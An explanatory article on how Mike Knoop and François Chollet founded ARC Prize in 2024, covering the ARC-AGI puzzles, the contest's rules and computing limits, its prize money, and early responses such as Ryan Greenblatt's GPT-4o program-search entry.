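# Mike Knoop, François Chollet and the founding of ARC Prize in 2024

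## What is ARC-AGI, and why did Mike Knoop want a prize for it?

ARC Prize is a public competition for AI systems that can solve ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy and that AI systems of the early 2020s mostly failed. Mike Knoop and François Chollet launched it on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. Knoop, who put up $1 million of his own money, had co-founded Zapier, which makes software that connects other companies' applications and automates routine work between them. Chollet was an AI researcher at Google and the creator of Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, according to The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research*. He had made the puzzles in 2019. When he and Knoop met in early 2024, the best AI score was about a third. AI systems have since come close to the maximum score, according to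 *PotARCin* (2026).

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The puzzles came out of an argument about how to judge AI. Researchers had usually judged a system by its skill at a particular task, such as chess or exam questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) objected that developers can push a system's score on almost any known task as high as they like with enough hand-written rules or training data, so we can learn little from the score about how the system would cope with a task nobody had planned for. Greg Kamradt, in *How the cofounder of Zapier recruited me*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could not play checkers.

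Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over some range of tasks. To compare two systems fairly, one has to allow for what each knew beforehand (its priors), how much it saw while learning (its experience), and how far the situations it then handled differed from the ones it had seen (the generalisation difficulty). Schematically, each task contributes

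skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is an average over the tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million. Their skill is equal, and if they started with the same knowledge, the program that needed ten hands is much the more intelligent. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures such quantities by the lengths of computer programs. Nobody can calculate those lengths exactly for a real system, so Chollet needed a practical test as well.

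Artificial general intelligence (AGI), on this view, is a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve problems that neither it nor its makers had prepared for. Knoop adopted this definition in full. He contrasted it with the one he associated with OpenAI, which defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work. He thought building such a system was a fine goal, and that existing kinds of model might be close to reaching it, but that the definition reflected what most people do for a living more than it described general intelligence.

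Chollet did not present his definition of intelligence as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that researchers who test the definition with a single class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class of puzzle. This problem applies more directly to Knoop's project, because his case for a prize depends on reading ARC-AGI scores as a measure of progress towards AGI.

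### What a solver has to do

An ARC-AGI task usually has about three example pairs of coloured grids. Each pair shows an input and its output. The solver works out the rule connecting them, then applies it to a new input and draws the output.

Here is a made-up task in the style of the simpler ones. The input in the first pair is a five-by-five black grid with a ring of eight green cells in the middle. In the output, the one black cell inside the ring has turned yellow. The second pair has two green shapes, a closed ring and a horseshoe. The inside of the ring turns yellow, and nothing happens to the horseshoe. In the third pair, a long green loop winds around six black cells, and all six turn yellow. The test is a larger grid with several green shapes on it.

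A person might first guess "put a yellow cell in the middle of every green shape", then drop that rule on seeing the horseshoe. "One yellow cell in every closed shape" fails on the long loop. "Turn every enclosed cell yellow" fits all three pairs, so the solver applies it to the test grid. Every cell of the answer has to be right, and the solver has two attempts.

Doing this takes some sense that touching cells form one object and that a closed shape has an inside, but no language or facts about the world. Chollet restricted the tasks to such "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four: objects, counting, simple geometry, symmetry, and the idea that something moves towards a goal. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that a puzzle in written English would favour whichever person or machine had read more English,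 so the comparison would no longer be about learning.

The grids can be as large as 30 by 30, with ten possible colours. A program receives the colours as digits from 0 to 9, and the choice of colours is arbitrary. The set is hard for machines because the rule changes with every task. One task in Chollet's paper is to complete a symmetrical pattern, and another is to slide a red object until it touches a blue one. John D. Cook's *The IQ Test That AI Can’t Pass* (2024), written five months before the prize, concluded that the usual method of training on past examples does not work on ARC. That was slightly too strong even then, because one of the best entries already relied on a language model trained on huge numbers of artificial ARC-like puzzles. But its makers also had to retrain the model on each new task, and Chollet said that such models scored 1 or 2% without this step.

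People do far better. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who attempted the hidden tasks scored 97% and 98%.

### The record that struck Knoop

Chollet ran the first contest in 2020 on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, with $20,000 in prizes. The winner, known as icecuber, solved 20% of the hidden tasks with a brute-force program that tried combinations of simple grid operations until one fitted the examples. No entry based on deep learning, the technique behind modern language models, scored above 1%. Chollet then worked with Lab42, a Swiss non-profit laboratory, to hold two "ARCathons", each with $100,000 in prizes. According to ARC Prize's timeline, 118 teams took part in 2022 and more than 265 in 2023, when two teams tied for first place at 30%. Chollet and colleagues report that one of the two, Jack Cole's MindsAI,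 had reached 33% by the end of the 2023 contest.

Scores on other benchmarks had risen much higher. Dwarkesh Patel said in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, his launch-day podcast interview with the founders, that the leading models scored 95% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Knoop had expected ARC-AGI to follow the same curve. Two weeks after the launch, he said in Sequoia Capital's *Zapier’s Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI* that progress on it had instead been "decelerating over time".

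The scores don't support the claim that progress was slowing. Between the 2020 contest and the end of 2023, the top score rose by 13 points, or roughly four points a year. That is a slowdown only if one counts the jump from nothing to 20% in the first contest, which was the first measurement anybody had made. By the time Knoop spoke, the top score was 39%, so the most recent progress was if anything the fastest, although the prize had begun by then and entrants had more than twice as much computing time as before. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The ARC Prize*, another podcast from the first weeks, Knoop said that every contest had used the same hidden tasks. This makes the scores comparable, but there are only 100 tasks, so a score of 20 or 30% has a sampling error of four or five points as an estimate of how a system would do on more puzzles of the same kind.

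It is fair to call this progress slow, since the best system of 2023 solved fewer tasks than the 2020 entries combined, which solved 49%. But nearly all of those entries used brute force, so about half of the test could be solved by a method that nobody would call intelligent. The rise from 20% to 33% may therefore not have reflected any progress towards generality.

### From Zapier to Chollet

Knoop first heard of Chollet's paper on a podcast in 2020. It interested him, but he put it aside because Zapier was trying to build a second product. He followed language models closely enough to give the whole company a presentation on GPT-3, which OpenAI released that year, and he believed he had a fair idea of what such models could do.

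In January 2022 a paper on "chain of thought" changed Knoop's mind. It showed that a language model solves many more problems if it writes out intermediate steps before answering. It unsettled Knoop that people had already been using models with this ability for more than a year. He was running product and engineering at Zapier, roughly half the company by his account, and in mid-2022 he gave up the executive post to do AI research with one of his co-founders. He wanted to know whether the field was on its way to AGI, because Zapier's plans depended on the answer and because, he says, he was curious.

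Knoop was building products with language models, and he needed to know which weaknesses would be fixed in the next model and which Zapier would have to work around. This led him to benchmarks and back to ARC-AGI. He started asking researchers he knew around San Francisco about it. About nine in ten had heard of Chollet, who had a large following on Twitter, but only one or two in ten had heard of the benchmark, and half of those were thinking of a different test called ARC. The survey was informal, but Patel, who talks to AI researchers for a living, had found the same thing among his friends.

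By then Knoop was spending nights and weekends on his own solver. Early in 2024 he flew out to show Chollet his ideas, and asked why so few people knew about the benchmark. Chollet answered that benchmarks become popular when they are already fairly tractable. One group publishes a first advance, other groups try to beat it, and the benchmark gets cited more and more. ARC-AGI was too hard for existing methods, so this process never started.

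This explanation is plausible, but it complicates Knoop's argument from the scores. If hardly any researchers were working on ARC-AGI, four years of low scores might reflect a lack of effort as much as a lack of ideas. Chollet would reply that the large laboratories had tried, got poor results and kept quiet about them. Knoop also knew of a handful of such attempts, but he dated them to several years earlier, with weaker models. Before the prize, nobody could really tell whether effort or ideas were lacking, and one merit of a large, well-publicised contest was that it would help to find out.

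### The argument for new ideas

Knoop's case starts from the claim that language models will not reach AGI through scale alone, meaning more data, more computing power and larger models. His reasoning comes mostly from Chollet, who describes a large language model as an enormous memory that can also fill in the gaps between the things it has stored. To solve a problem, the model retrieves a stored solution pattern and puts in the new values. Scaling adds patterns, which makes the model more useful and raises its score on any test where stored patterns are enough, but it doesn't let the model put together a new solution when no stored one fits. Developers can't store everything in advance, because the world keeps changing.

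Patel pushed back on this for much of an hour. His best point was that many believers in scaling already agreed with Chollet that a model needs some way to deliberate and adapt while it works on a problem. They expected researchers to add one within a couple of years, on top of what the models had learned from text. Chollet thought this addition was the whole difficulty and the memory was the easy part, and he said more than once that experiments would settle the disagreement. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Knoop for The Cognitive Revolution, disagreed more strongly. After three years of heavy use, he found the models' progress in reasoning unmistakable and did not accept that anything had stalled.

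If scale is not enough, the field needs new ideas, and Knoop believed it had become worse at producing them. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and Google's on Gemini had left out the technical detail. Yet language models had come out of six or seven years of published work, in which people at different institutions built on one another's results. Commercial success had ended that openness and drawn money and talent into one approach. Chollet blamed OpenAI for both effects and guessed that it had set AGI back by five to ten years.

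Knoop also told Sequoia's interviewers that most of the big laboratories were working on new ideas internally, and that they talked up scale in public partly to discourage competitors. If so, secrecy was slowing the spread of new ideas, but it is less clear that it was reducing their number. His complaint is stronger as a complaint about who can build on those ideas.

Finally, Knoop thought a breakthrough was more likely to come from an outsider, who might bring an idea from another field. Nearly everyone who had worked on ARC-AGI, he said, came from outside the large laboratories, including engineers, video game programmers and people with a background in physics. The contest's history only weakly supports his view, since outsiders were bound to lead while insiders ignored it. But sponsoring a prize made sense even if outsiders were no better, because they were numerous and cheap to reach,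 and most of them had never heard of the problem.

### Why a prize

Knoop thought prizes could be "outrageously effective" under narrow conditions. Progress has to depend on finding an idea, and one person or a small team has to be able to find it. Other people must then be able to check the result quickly, reproduce it and build on it. ARC-AGI seemed to him to meet all these conditions. An entry is a piece of software, a computer can score it against hidden answers within hours, and anyone can run the code once it is public. He could be least sure that progress depended on finding an idea, for the reason already given about effort. Two earlier contests had each offered $100,000 and drawn little notice, so he was paying a larger sum in good part for publicity. He said that more awareness was the way to get more ideas.

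The model for the prize was the Vesuvius Challenge, also known as the Scroll Prize, which Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross had backed. It paid people to read papyrus scrolls buried at Herculaneum by the eruption of Vesuvius. Luke Farritor, a 22-year-old winner, listened to Patel's podcast, and Patel hoped another listener would solve ARC-AGI. The comparison is encouraging about who might enter, but less helpful for judging what a win would be worth. The Vesuvius sponsors wanted to read the scrolls themselves, whereas solving ARC-AGI's coloured grids matters only if the method is useful for something else.

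Knoop then needed people to run the competition. Kamradt had once interviewed him about how Zapier got its employees to use AI, and the two had kept in touch. Early in 2024 Knoop told him "We gotta blow this up". Kamradt had no idea what ARC was at the time, but he agreed to help run the competition. Bryan Landers, the fourth member of the team, designed and built the website, and Lab42 helped bring over entrants from its ARCathons. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* lists Chollet and Knoop as founding the organisation in April 2024 and Kamradt as its president, although the group's own timeline shows it becoming a non-profit foundation only in 2025. When the first competition ended, Knoop wrote for ARC Prize (2024) that it would not have succeeded without Kamradt and Landers.

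In the post that announced the prize, Knoop gave it three goals. He wanted more researchers to work on new ideas. He also wanted a public measure of progress, or lack of progress, towards AGI, and told Sequoia's interviewers that policymakers, students and investors should be able to consult it. Finally, he wanted a solution that would teach people something about intelligence. Kamradt put this last hope fairly modestly, saying that whatever solved ARC-AGI would not itself be AGI but might contain one or two of the missing pieces.

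## What did a team have to do to win the money?

To win the Grand Prize, a team had to write a program that could solve 85% of a set of puzzles the team had never seen. The program had to run on a single graphics card with no internet connection, and the team then had to release the program for free.

### From upload to score

A team developed its program on its own machines, with as much time and hardware as it had, then uploaded the code and any model it needed to Kaggle. Kaggle ran the program on the 100 tasks of the private evaluation set, with the usual two attempts at every test input. The team received a score but never saw the tasks.

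Kaggle's machine had one P100, a graphics processor from 2016 with 16 gigabytes of memory. The program had to finish within 12 hours, an average of 7.2 minutes per task. Within that time, the rules allowed almost anything. A program could even keep training its model on the examples in the hidden tasks, as the leading team's did. But it could not go online, which ruled out GPT-4o, Claude and every other model that runs only on its owner's servers.

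At first a team could submit five entries a day. The organisers soon cut this to three to prevent overfitting, as ARC Prize's *Community Newsletter 2* (2024) reported. Overfitting here means tuning a program to the quirks of one test. If a team changes one routine and its score rises from 30 to 31, it has learned something about the hidden tasks. After a few hundred such changes, its program may suit those 100 tasks but do no better on any others. Even three entries a day allowed about 450 over the five-month contest.

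### Four sets of tasks

| Set | Tasks | Who could see them | Use in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training set | 400 (easier) | Anyone | Developing a solver |
| Public evaluation set | 400 | Anyone | Testing one's own solver; scores on ARC-AGI-Pub |
| Semi-private evaluation set | 100 | The organisers, and companies whose models ran on them | Checking scores on ARC-AGI-Pub |
| Private evaluation set | 100 | Very few people | Prize scores |

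Only the private set counted towards the prizes, because the public answers had been online for years and language models train on much of what is online. Knoop doubted that the models had simply memorised the answers. He told Nathan Labenz on The Cognitive Revolution that they had more likely learned programs that people had written for the public tasks and posted. Hidden tasks also guard against the hand-written rules that Chollet had objected to in other tests.

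Within a month of the launch, the organisers had rerun icecuber's winning program from 2020. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that it scored 39% on the public evaluation set and 17% on the semi-private one. The same program had scored 20% on the private set, so the two hidden sets look about equally hard and the public set much easier, at least for this program. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% on the public set and 14% on the semi-private one, and GPT-4o scored 9% and 5%.

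The organisers had meant all the evaluation sets to be equally hard. They suggested that leaked answers, overfitting, small samples or a real difference in difficulty might explain the gap. Leaks into training data cannot fully explain it, because icecuber's program did not learn from the web.

### The prize money

At the launch, Knoop described a $500,000 Grand Prize and $100,000 in progress prizes, which would go to the year's best work even if nobody reached 85%. Those add up to $600,000, but Turing Post's *FOD#57* put the advertised pool at $1.1 million.

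By the autumn, ARC Prize's homepage listed higher amounts: $600,000 for the Grand Prize and $125,000 for progress prizes, plus $150,000 for ARC-AGI-Pub, $75,000 for improving the benchmark and $75,000 for events. These add up to $1,025,000, but only $725,000 of that was prize money. The ARC-AGI-Pub money was for reimbursing costs, and the last two items were not for entrants.

It is unclear why the prizes went up, and ARC Prize did not explain the increase on its homepage. It probably came in late summer or early autumn, because the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell still gave the Grand Prize as $500,000 in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, about two months after the launch.

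A team that scored below 85% was competing for far less. Mitchell reported that the largest progress prize at the time was $25,000. According to ARC Prize (2025), the organisers eventually divided $50,000 among the five highest-scoring teams and $75,000 among three research papers.

In January 2025 Knoop and Chollet said they had been the project's only funders so far. They did not say how much, if anything, Chollet had added to Knoop's $1 million. Kaggle donated the computing time. The homepage also named Lab42 and an organisation called Infinite Monkey as presenters of the prize, but if the founders' statement is right, neither was a significant funder.

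ARC Prize Inc., the organization behind the contest, was described by Knoop as a nonprofit in June 2024. Half a year later, McKay reported in *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* that it would move to 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, and begin raising funds. ARC Prize now takes donations from individuals, foundations and AI laboratories, including credits for using the laboratories' models. It says that donors get no access to the hidden tasks and no influence over what it tests or publishes.

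### Why 85%?

On Kaggle the organisers wrote that "Humans easily score 85%" while the best AI systems scored only 34%. Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site, quoted the passage that summer. The human figure came from a study in which researchers gave 40 tasks to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs. The workers solved about 84% of them, and Big Think later cited that number as the share most people can solve. But the 40 tasks came from the public training set, which is the easiest, while the AI systems' 34% was a score on the harder private set.

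Someone Knoop identified only as Max pointed out the mistake. The day after the launch, Knoop published a correction in an update for ARC Prize (2024), wrote "This is on me", and changed the website. He added that humans can solve every ARC-AGI task, since people had checked them all by hand. Somebody can therefore solve each task, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Even the two people who attempted the private set each missed a few.

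The average worker would presumably have scored below 84% on the harder tasks, so winning the Grand Prize probably required better than average human performance. Knoop conceded that the target was "somewhat arbitrary". He and his colleagues had considered targets as high as 95 or 100%, but chose 85% partly because of existing research on human performance and partly because it seemed high enough to count as solving the benchmark while allowing for flaws in the puzzles.

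With only 100 tasks, chance would also have affected whether a program near the 85% threshold reached it. A program able to solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run would get 85 or more right on about one in four random sets of 100.

### Giving the code away

A team that reached the target had to put its methods and code into the public domain, in a form other people could run, before it was entitled to any money. Earlier ARC contests had not required this, and Knoop said little was known about how past entries worked.

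Entries closed on 10 November and papers were due on the 12th. ARC Prize's *2024 Code Submissions Closed* (2024) gave teams until 24 November to publish their code and set 6 December for announcing the winners. The organisers planned to go down the ranking until they had five eligible teams, skipping any that would not publish their code or that lived in countries where Kaggle could not pay prizes.

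The yearly rounds were part of the same plan. Knoop expected the benchmark to take several years to solve. If the best entries were made public at the end of each round, everyone could start the next one from the best existing code.

Labenz noticed a weakness in the plan. Teams saw their scores during the contest but did not have to commit to publishing until the end, so a team with a breakthrough could keep it secret and start a company, or sell its services to a large laboratory. Knoop agreed that this might happen. Some company founders had already posted on Twitter, perhaps not quite seriously, that anyone with a solution should keep the code private and come to them for a $10 million salary.

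He answered that the contest would continue until somebody solved the benchmark openly, and that news of a private solution would spur other teams on. In the 2020 contest, he said, one entrant would raise the best score by three or four points and the rest would catch up within days. This is weak evidence that teams would catch up with a private solution, because a rise of three or four points is much easier to match than a leap from about 40% to 85% by a secret method. Teams also had a real incentive to keep a valuable method secret, as MindsAI showed when it led the 2024 contest and chose not to publish.

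The condition was also unclear about software a team had not written itself. Many companies let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers set during training, but restrict what people may do with them. In the LessWrong discussion *Francois Chollet inadvertently limits his claim on ARC-AGI*, one participant called the rules "really hazy" on such models. ARC Prize did say that entrants could use Llama 3, which Meta distributes under its own licence, and Knoop agreed that they could use other people's models and software with an appropriate licence.

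That settled what a team could run but left some doubt about what a winner had to release, because a team can't put Meta's model into the public domain as it can its own code. Under the rules that ARC Prize (2025) published for the following year, the team's own work needed public-domain-style terms and everything else needed an open-source licence.

### Was the computing limit fair?

According to Knoop, people complained most about the contest's limits on computing power and internet access. Labenz estimated that a used P100 cost about $300, so over two years of use, a 12-hour run would cost roughly $1 including electricity, or one cent per task. Knoop thought renting the same hardware would cost $20 or $30. ARC Prize later wrote that ARC-AGI-Pub, which had a $10,000 cap, allowed a thousand times the budget of a Kaggle entry. That implies about $10 per Kaggle entry, or ten cents per task.

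The card's memory was also a tight constraint. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at the usual two bytes each, fills all 16 gigabytes and leaves no room to run it, so a team would have had to compress it. The leading entry in July 2024, which scored 39%, used a model with only about 220 million parameters. Still, Knoop's best guess was that seven billion parameters and 10,000 lines of code would be enough to reach 85%.

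Knoop first defended the limit by appealing to Chollet's definition, since a test that allows unlimited resources doesn't measure efficiency. He asked people to notice how they solve a puzzle themselves. They look at it and seriously consider perhaps three to five possible rules, while a brute-force program would try many thousands.

This defence fits the definition only loosely. Chollet's formula accounts for prior knowledge and experience, but not computing time. The contest put no limit on training before submission, which is when a model gets most of its experience. A team could train a model on millions of artificial puzzles for months and still comply with the rules. When Labenz raised this, Knoop replied that human brains are also the product of a long, resource-intensive search, through evolution. That is a reasonable point about what people start with, but the 12-hour limit still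 tests how efficiently a finished system runs, while Chollet's definition is mainly about how little a system needs in order to learn.

The founders also argued that without a limit on computing power, brute force, the method icecuber's program used, would win. ARC Prize wrote that such a search could solve the benchmark, and that with a datacentre "It wouldn't even be that expensive".

How much extra computing power helps depends on how long the programs have to be. If a search can choose among 100 basic operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs, a million three-step programs and a trillion six-step programs. Each extra step makes the search 100 times longer, so a team with 10,000 times the computing power can search programs only two steps longer. Knoop made much the same point to Labenz, saying that reaching 85% would need something well beyond brute force because the number of combinations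 grows so quickly. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a datacentre could do the job cheaply. Still, brute force had picked up many easy points in the 2020 contest, so the founders had good reason to worry about it even if it could never have won the Grand Prize.

There were also practical reasons for limiting the computing. Kaggle was paying for it, and Knoop said, "we have to pick a starting line somewhere". The organisers had already doubled the allowance because the best entry of 2023 had used all of its time. Four weeks into the new contest, Knoop said that the top entries were again reaching their limits, and he promised further increases in later years. If the best programs are running out of time, their scores depend partly on the hardware, which is awkward for a contest meant to reward new ideas.

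The ban on internet access was better justified, because an online program could copy the hidden tasks and send them to its makers. Even a team that didn't intend to cheat would pass the tasks to OpenAI if its program queried GPT-4o. If the tasks had leaked, later scores would have meant little, and the organisers would have lost their only comparison with earlier contests.

Efficiency and secrecy explain why GPT-4o could not enter, but they don't answer the people who wanted the strongest models tested. Much of the complaint was about what the founders concluded from a contest without GPT-4o. ARC Prize announced on its homepage that progress towards AGI had stalled. One critic in the LessWrong discussion objected that the contest measured how good open-source AI could get, not whether any AI can be general. This criticism of the main contest is right, and the organisers had in effect accepted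 it by opening a second leaderboard.

### ARC-AGI-Pub

A trial version of the second leaderboard was running the day after the launch. Entries could use the internet and any commercial model, and each run could cost up to $10,000. If that sum covered the 400 public evaluation tasks, the limit was $25 per task, about 250 times the roughly ten cents available on Kaggle.

Anyone could look up the answers to the public tasks, so the organisers ran each candidate for a high score again on the new semi-private set. ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) explains that they did not use the private set, so that nothing could leak from the prize contest. A score counted if the two results agreed closely, which ARC Prize's current policy defines for ARC-AGI-1 as a difference of no more than ten percentage points. By that standard, icecuber's program would fail by a wide margin. An entry by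 Ryan Greenblatt that used GPT-4o to write programs, one of the first on the leaderboard, passed with 42% on the public tasks and 43% on the semi-private ones.

Entrants had to publish their code here too, but there was no prize. ARC Prize offered to reimburse up to $2,500 of the model costs of checking an entry if the entry beat the existing record by at least 1%. It set aside $150,000 for this, enough for 60 payments of the full amount. Entrants had to pay any costs above $2,500 themselves, which ARC Prize presented as an incentive to write cheaper programs. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubted that recognition alone would attract enough people.

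Knoop hoped the second leaderboard would lead to progress on the first. Beginners could start with a commercial model, which is much easier than training one. Once somebody had shown that a score was possible with a large budget, others would look for a way to reach it on Kaggle's hardware. To adapt a method that relied on GPT-4o, they would first have needed a model nearly as capable that was free to download and small enough to run on a 16-gigabyte card.

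## How was the prize received in its first months?

ARC Prize drew far more attention than the earlier contests had, and some of the most useful came from people who thought its founders were wrong. Six days after the launch, one of these critics announced that he had beaten the record with GPT-4o.

ARC Prize counted 675,000 views on social media and 15,000 visits to its website within about a day of the launch. By then 700 people had entered on Kaggle, but only 30 teams had a score, and the best was 18%. Two weeks later Knoop told Sequoia Capital's interviewers that the views had passed a million. To attract this attention, the organisers had spent hundreds of hours on a website where visitors could try the puzzles and see a chart of AI's slow progress on them. Daniel Gross, one of the Vesuvius Challenge's backers, had advised them to treat the prize like a startup.

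The press mostly presented the prize as a judgment against large language models. The Decoder's headline described an effort to turn researchers "away from LLMs", and Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* opened with Knoop's line "Scale is not all you need." This coverage went a little further than Knoop himself, who was almost certain that a winning entry would include deep learning and thought it might also include a language model.

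Knoop saw two camps form on Twitter: people who agreed that AI needed new ideas and wanted to find them, and people who wanted to prove him wrong by solving the puzzles with existing models. He was happy to have both. Anyone who seriously tried to refute him would also be working on the benchmark.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, fitted neither camp. In *AI #69*, Mowshowitz (2024) called the prize "awesome" but thought Chollet had exaggerated how well the puzzles resist memorisation. He had solved the sample puzzles by trying familiar patterns such as symmetry, enclosure and finding a path. Chollet's design allows for some of this, because core knowledge consists of familiar patterns and the puzzles test whether a solver can choose and combine them. But the success of brute force suggested that many tasks required little combining.

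### Greenblatt's 8,000 programs

While preparing to interview the founders, Patel asked Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, about ARC-AGI. Shlegeris thought language models could surely beat the record, and he put this to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt (2024), in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*, describes what he did with six days of work and about $40,000 worth of GPT-4o. ("SoTA" stands for "state of the art".)

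Greenblatt asked GPT-4o to write Python programs that would turn each example input into its output, rather than asking for the answer grid directly, because a computer can test the programs on the examples. Melanie Mitchell estimated that the prompt was about as long as a 50-page thesis. It showed the task both as images and as text, with lists of the shapes in each grid and of the cells that changed. GPT-4o needed the text because it was poor at reading grids from images and could not make out the colours in those larger than about 12 by 12 cells. Greenblatt also wrote several examples of somebody reasoning step by step to a rule and then coding it.

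GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs for each task, most of them wrong. In the made-up task described earlier, every cell enclosed by a green shape turns yellow. A program might colour only one cell inside each closed shape. It would get the ring and the horseshoe right, but leave five of the six cells inside the long loop black. Greenblatt's code would rank this program highly, because so few cells were wrong. He took the 12 most promising programs for each task, showed GPT-4o how their outputs differed from the correct ones, and asked for corrections. This produced about 3,000 more programs.

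Finally, his code took every program that fitted all the examples, ran it on the test input, and submitted the three most common outputs. A wrong program can fit three examples by luck, but many wrong programs are less likely to produce the same wrong output.

Greenblatt's method solved 50 of 100 tasks he sampled from the public evaluation set. His simplest prompt, with 1,024 programs per task, had solved 25%. Better prompts and more programs raised the score to 37%, and the corrections added the other 13 points. Each doubling of the number of programs added about three points, so he estimated that reaching 70% would take around two million programs per task.

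### Was it a record?

Shlegeris announced the result on Twitter as 51%, the score of a slightly earlier version, against a previous record of 34%. But the 34% was a score on the private evaluation set. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that the record-holding system had scored 52% on the public tasks, so Greenblatt had not beaten it on the only available comparison. He had also used three guesses per task when the contest allowed two, although the extra guess added only two points. Greenblatt accepted the correction and said he would not have claimed a record if he had known about the 52%.

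A fairer comparison came at the end of June, when ARC Prize published scores that it had checked on the semi-private evaluation set.

| System | Public tasks | Hidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Previous record-holder | 52% | 34% (private) |
| Greenblatt, as first posted | 50% (sample of 100) | – |
| Greenblatt, as verified | 42% | 43% (semi-private) |
| icecuber's 2020 program | 39% | 17% (semi-private) |
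| GPT-4o, prompted directly | 9% | 5% (semi-private) |

The verified run used only 2,048 programs per task, which probably explains most of the fall from 50% to 42% on the public tasks. Greenblatt's score did not drop on the hidden tasks, while the previous record-holder's had dropped by 18 points. Some readers had objected that GPT-4o must have seen the public answers during training. If that had been the main reason for its success, its score should have dropped on the hidden tasks.

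The record on the private set had risen to 39% by then. Greenblatt's four-point lead on 100 tasks could easily be chance, and the two hidden sets may not be equally hard. Still, using a general-purpose model, he had at least roughly matched the best specialised system. By his own estimate, he used more than 1,000 times as much computing per task as earlier work.

### The model or the search?

Greenblatt concluded that "Progress has not stalled", and expected larger models with suitable tools to solve ARC-AGI, as had happened with other benchmarks. He also disputed Chollet's claim that language models learn nothing while they run. He argued that to solve half of these tasks, GPT-4o must have learned at least a little on each one from the examples in its prompt. Picking the best of some 6,000 programs could not explain this success, he said, because 6,000 random Python programs would almost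 never include a correct one.

In a reply that another commenter quoted under the post, Chollet said Greenblatt had done program synthesis. The search for a program would be hopelessly long without guidance, and a language model can direct it to the right area. Chollet called this combination "neurosymbolic", meaning part neural network and part explicit code, and pointed to a talk he had given about it in March, before Greenblatt's result. Knoop similarly thought the new idea was the "outer loop" around GPT-4o, the code that collected programs, tested them and chose among them.

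Greenblatt answered that if a Python interpreter is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the claim that AI needs neurosymbolic methods is not very interesting. He added that human software engineers are also much worse at their jobs without an interpreter, and nobody concludes from this that they lack intelligence.

In the verified results on the semi-private tasks, Greenblatt's combination of GPT-4o and search scored nearly twice the combined total of GPT-4o without search and icecuber's search without a language model. This suggests that both parts mattered, though the comparison is rough because icecuber's program used far less computing. Chollet was right that GPT-4o could not do much alone. But the result weakens Knoop's claim that progress had stalled for lack of new ideas, because Greenblatt's search was hardly new. He built it in under a week and compared it himself to AlphaCode,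 a DeepMind system that generated up to a million programs for a single problem.

In September OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers. ARC Prize said o1's reported results were very similar to Greenblatt's, in that accuracy rose by a steady amount each time the computing power doubled. If OpenAI had found a way to train a model to search on its own, it would be much harder to tell whether the model or the search was responsible for the results.

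### How much brute force could do

Mitchell was more interested in whether a method like Greenblatt's involves any abstraction at all than in who deserved the credit. In *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, she compared it to computer chess. A chess program looks ahead through a huge number of positions, while a good human player recognises the kind of position on the board and considers only a few moves. The better a player is at abstraction, the less they have to search. She would be disappointed if somebody solved ARC mostly by searching, and she had similar doubts about MindsAI, which led the contest with 43% by August. As far as she could tell, its rise from 34% came largely from more computing.

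Labenz did not think this mattered much in practice. Introducing The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Knoop, he said that a system fast and cheap enough to compete with people would change daily life whether or not it worked as we think intelligence should. That is a good answer about economic effects, but it doesn't help Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns and needs a high score to be evidence of that efficiency.

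The 2020 contest already gave reason to doubt such evidence, since its mostly brute-force entries had together solved about half of the private tasks. Knoop told Labenz that in some respects the newer systems were only catching up. The combined figure somewhat overstates what brute force could do, because it counts a task as solved if any entry solved it, while a single program has to settle on two answers. Even so, a score below about 50% could not show on its own that a system had gone beyond brute force. A score of 85% would have been much better evidence, because a winner would have needed to solve at least 36 of the 51 private tasks that no entry solved in 2020.

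Mitchell also cited Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. A team that wants $500,000 has an incentive to build whatever raises its score on the 100 hidden tasks, including methods that would be useless elsewhere. She suggested changing those tasks continually. Knoop planned to change the test less often. After the 2024 contest, he wanted to study the tasks that brute force had failed to solve and model a larger test on them, with at least twice as many hidden tasks. He would not change the test during a contest, and constant changes would have made it hard to compare scores from different years.

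### Was the prize too small, and did the puzzles matter?

Many people told the organisers that $1 million was trivial compared with the value of AGI. Knoop replied in ARC Prize's first update that even a small sum could buy the publicity he wanted. The prize was too small to do much else. By Knoop's rough count, investors had put $20 billion into language-model startups in 2023 and perhaps a couple of hundred million into companies trying new approaches.

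Greenblatt's attempt supports Knoop's reply. It used about $40,000 worth of GPT-4o, more than the largest progress prize at the time, and the rules made it ineligible for any prize. Evidently publicity and a claim worth refuting were enough to motivate him, though someone with a full solution might still have preferred to sell it.

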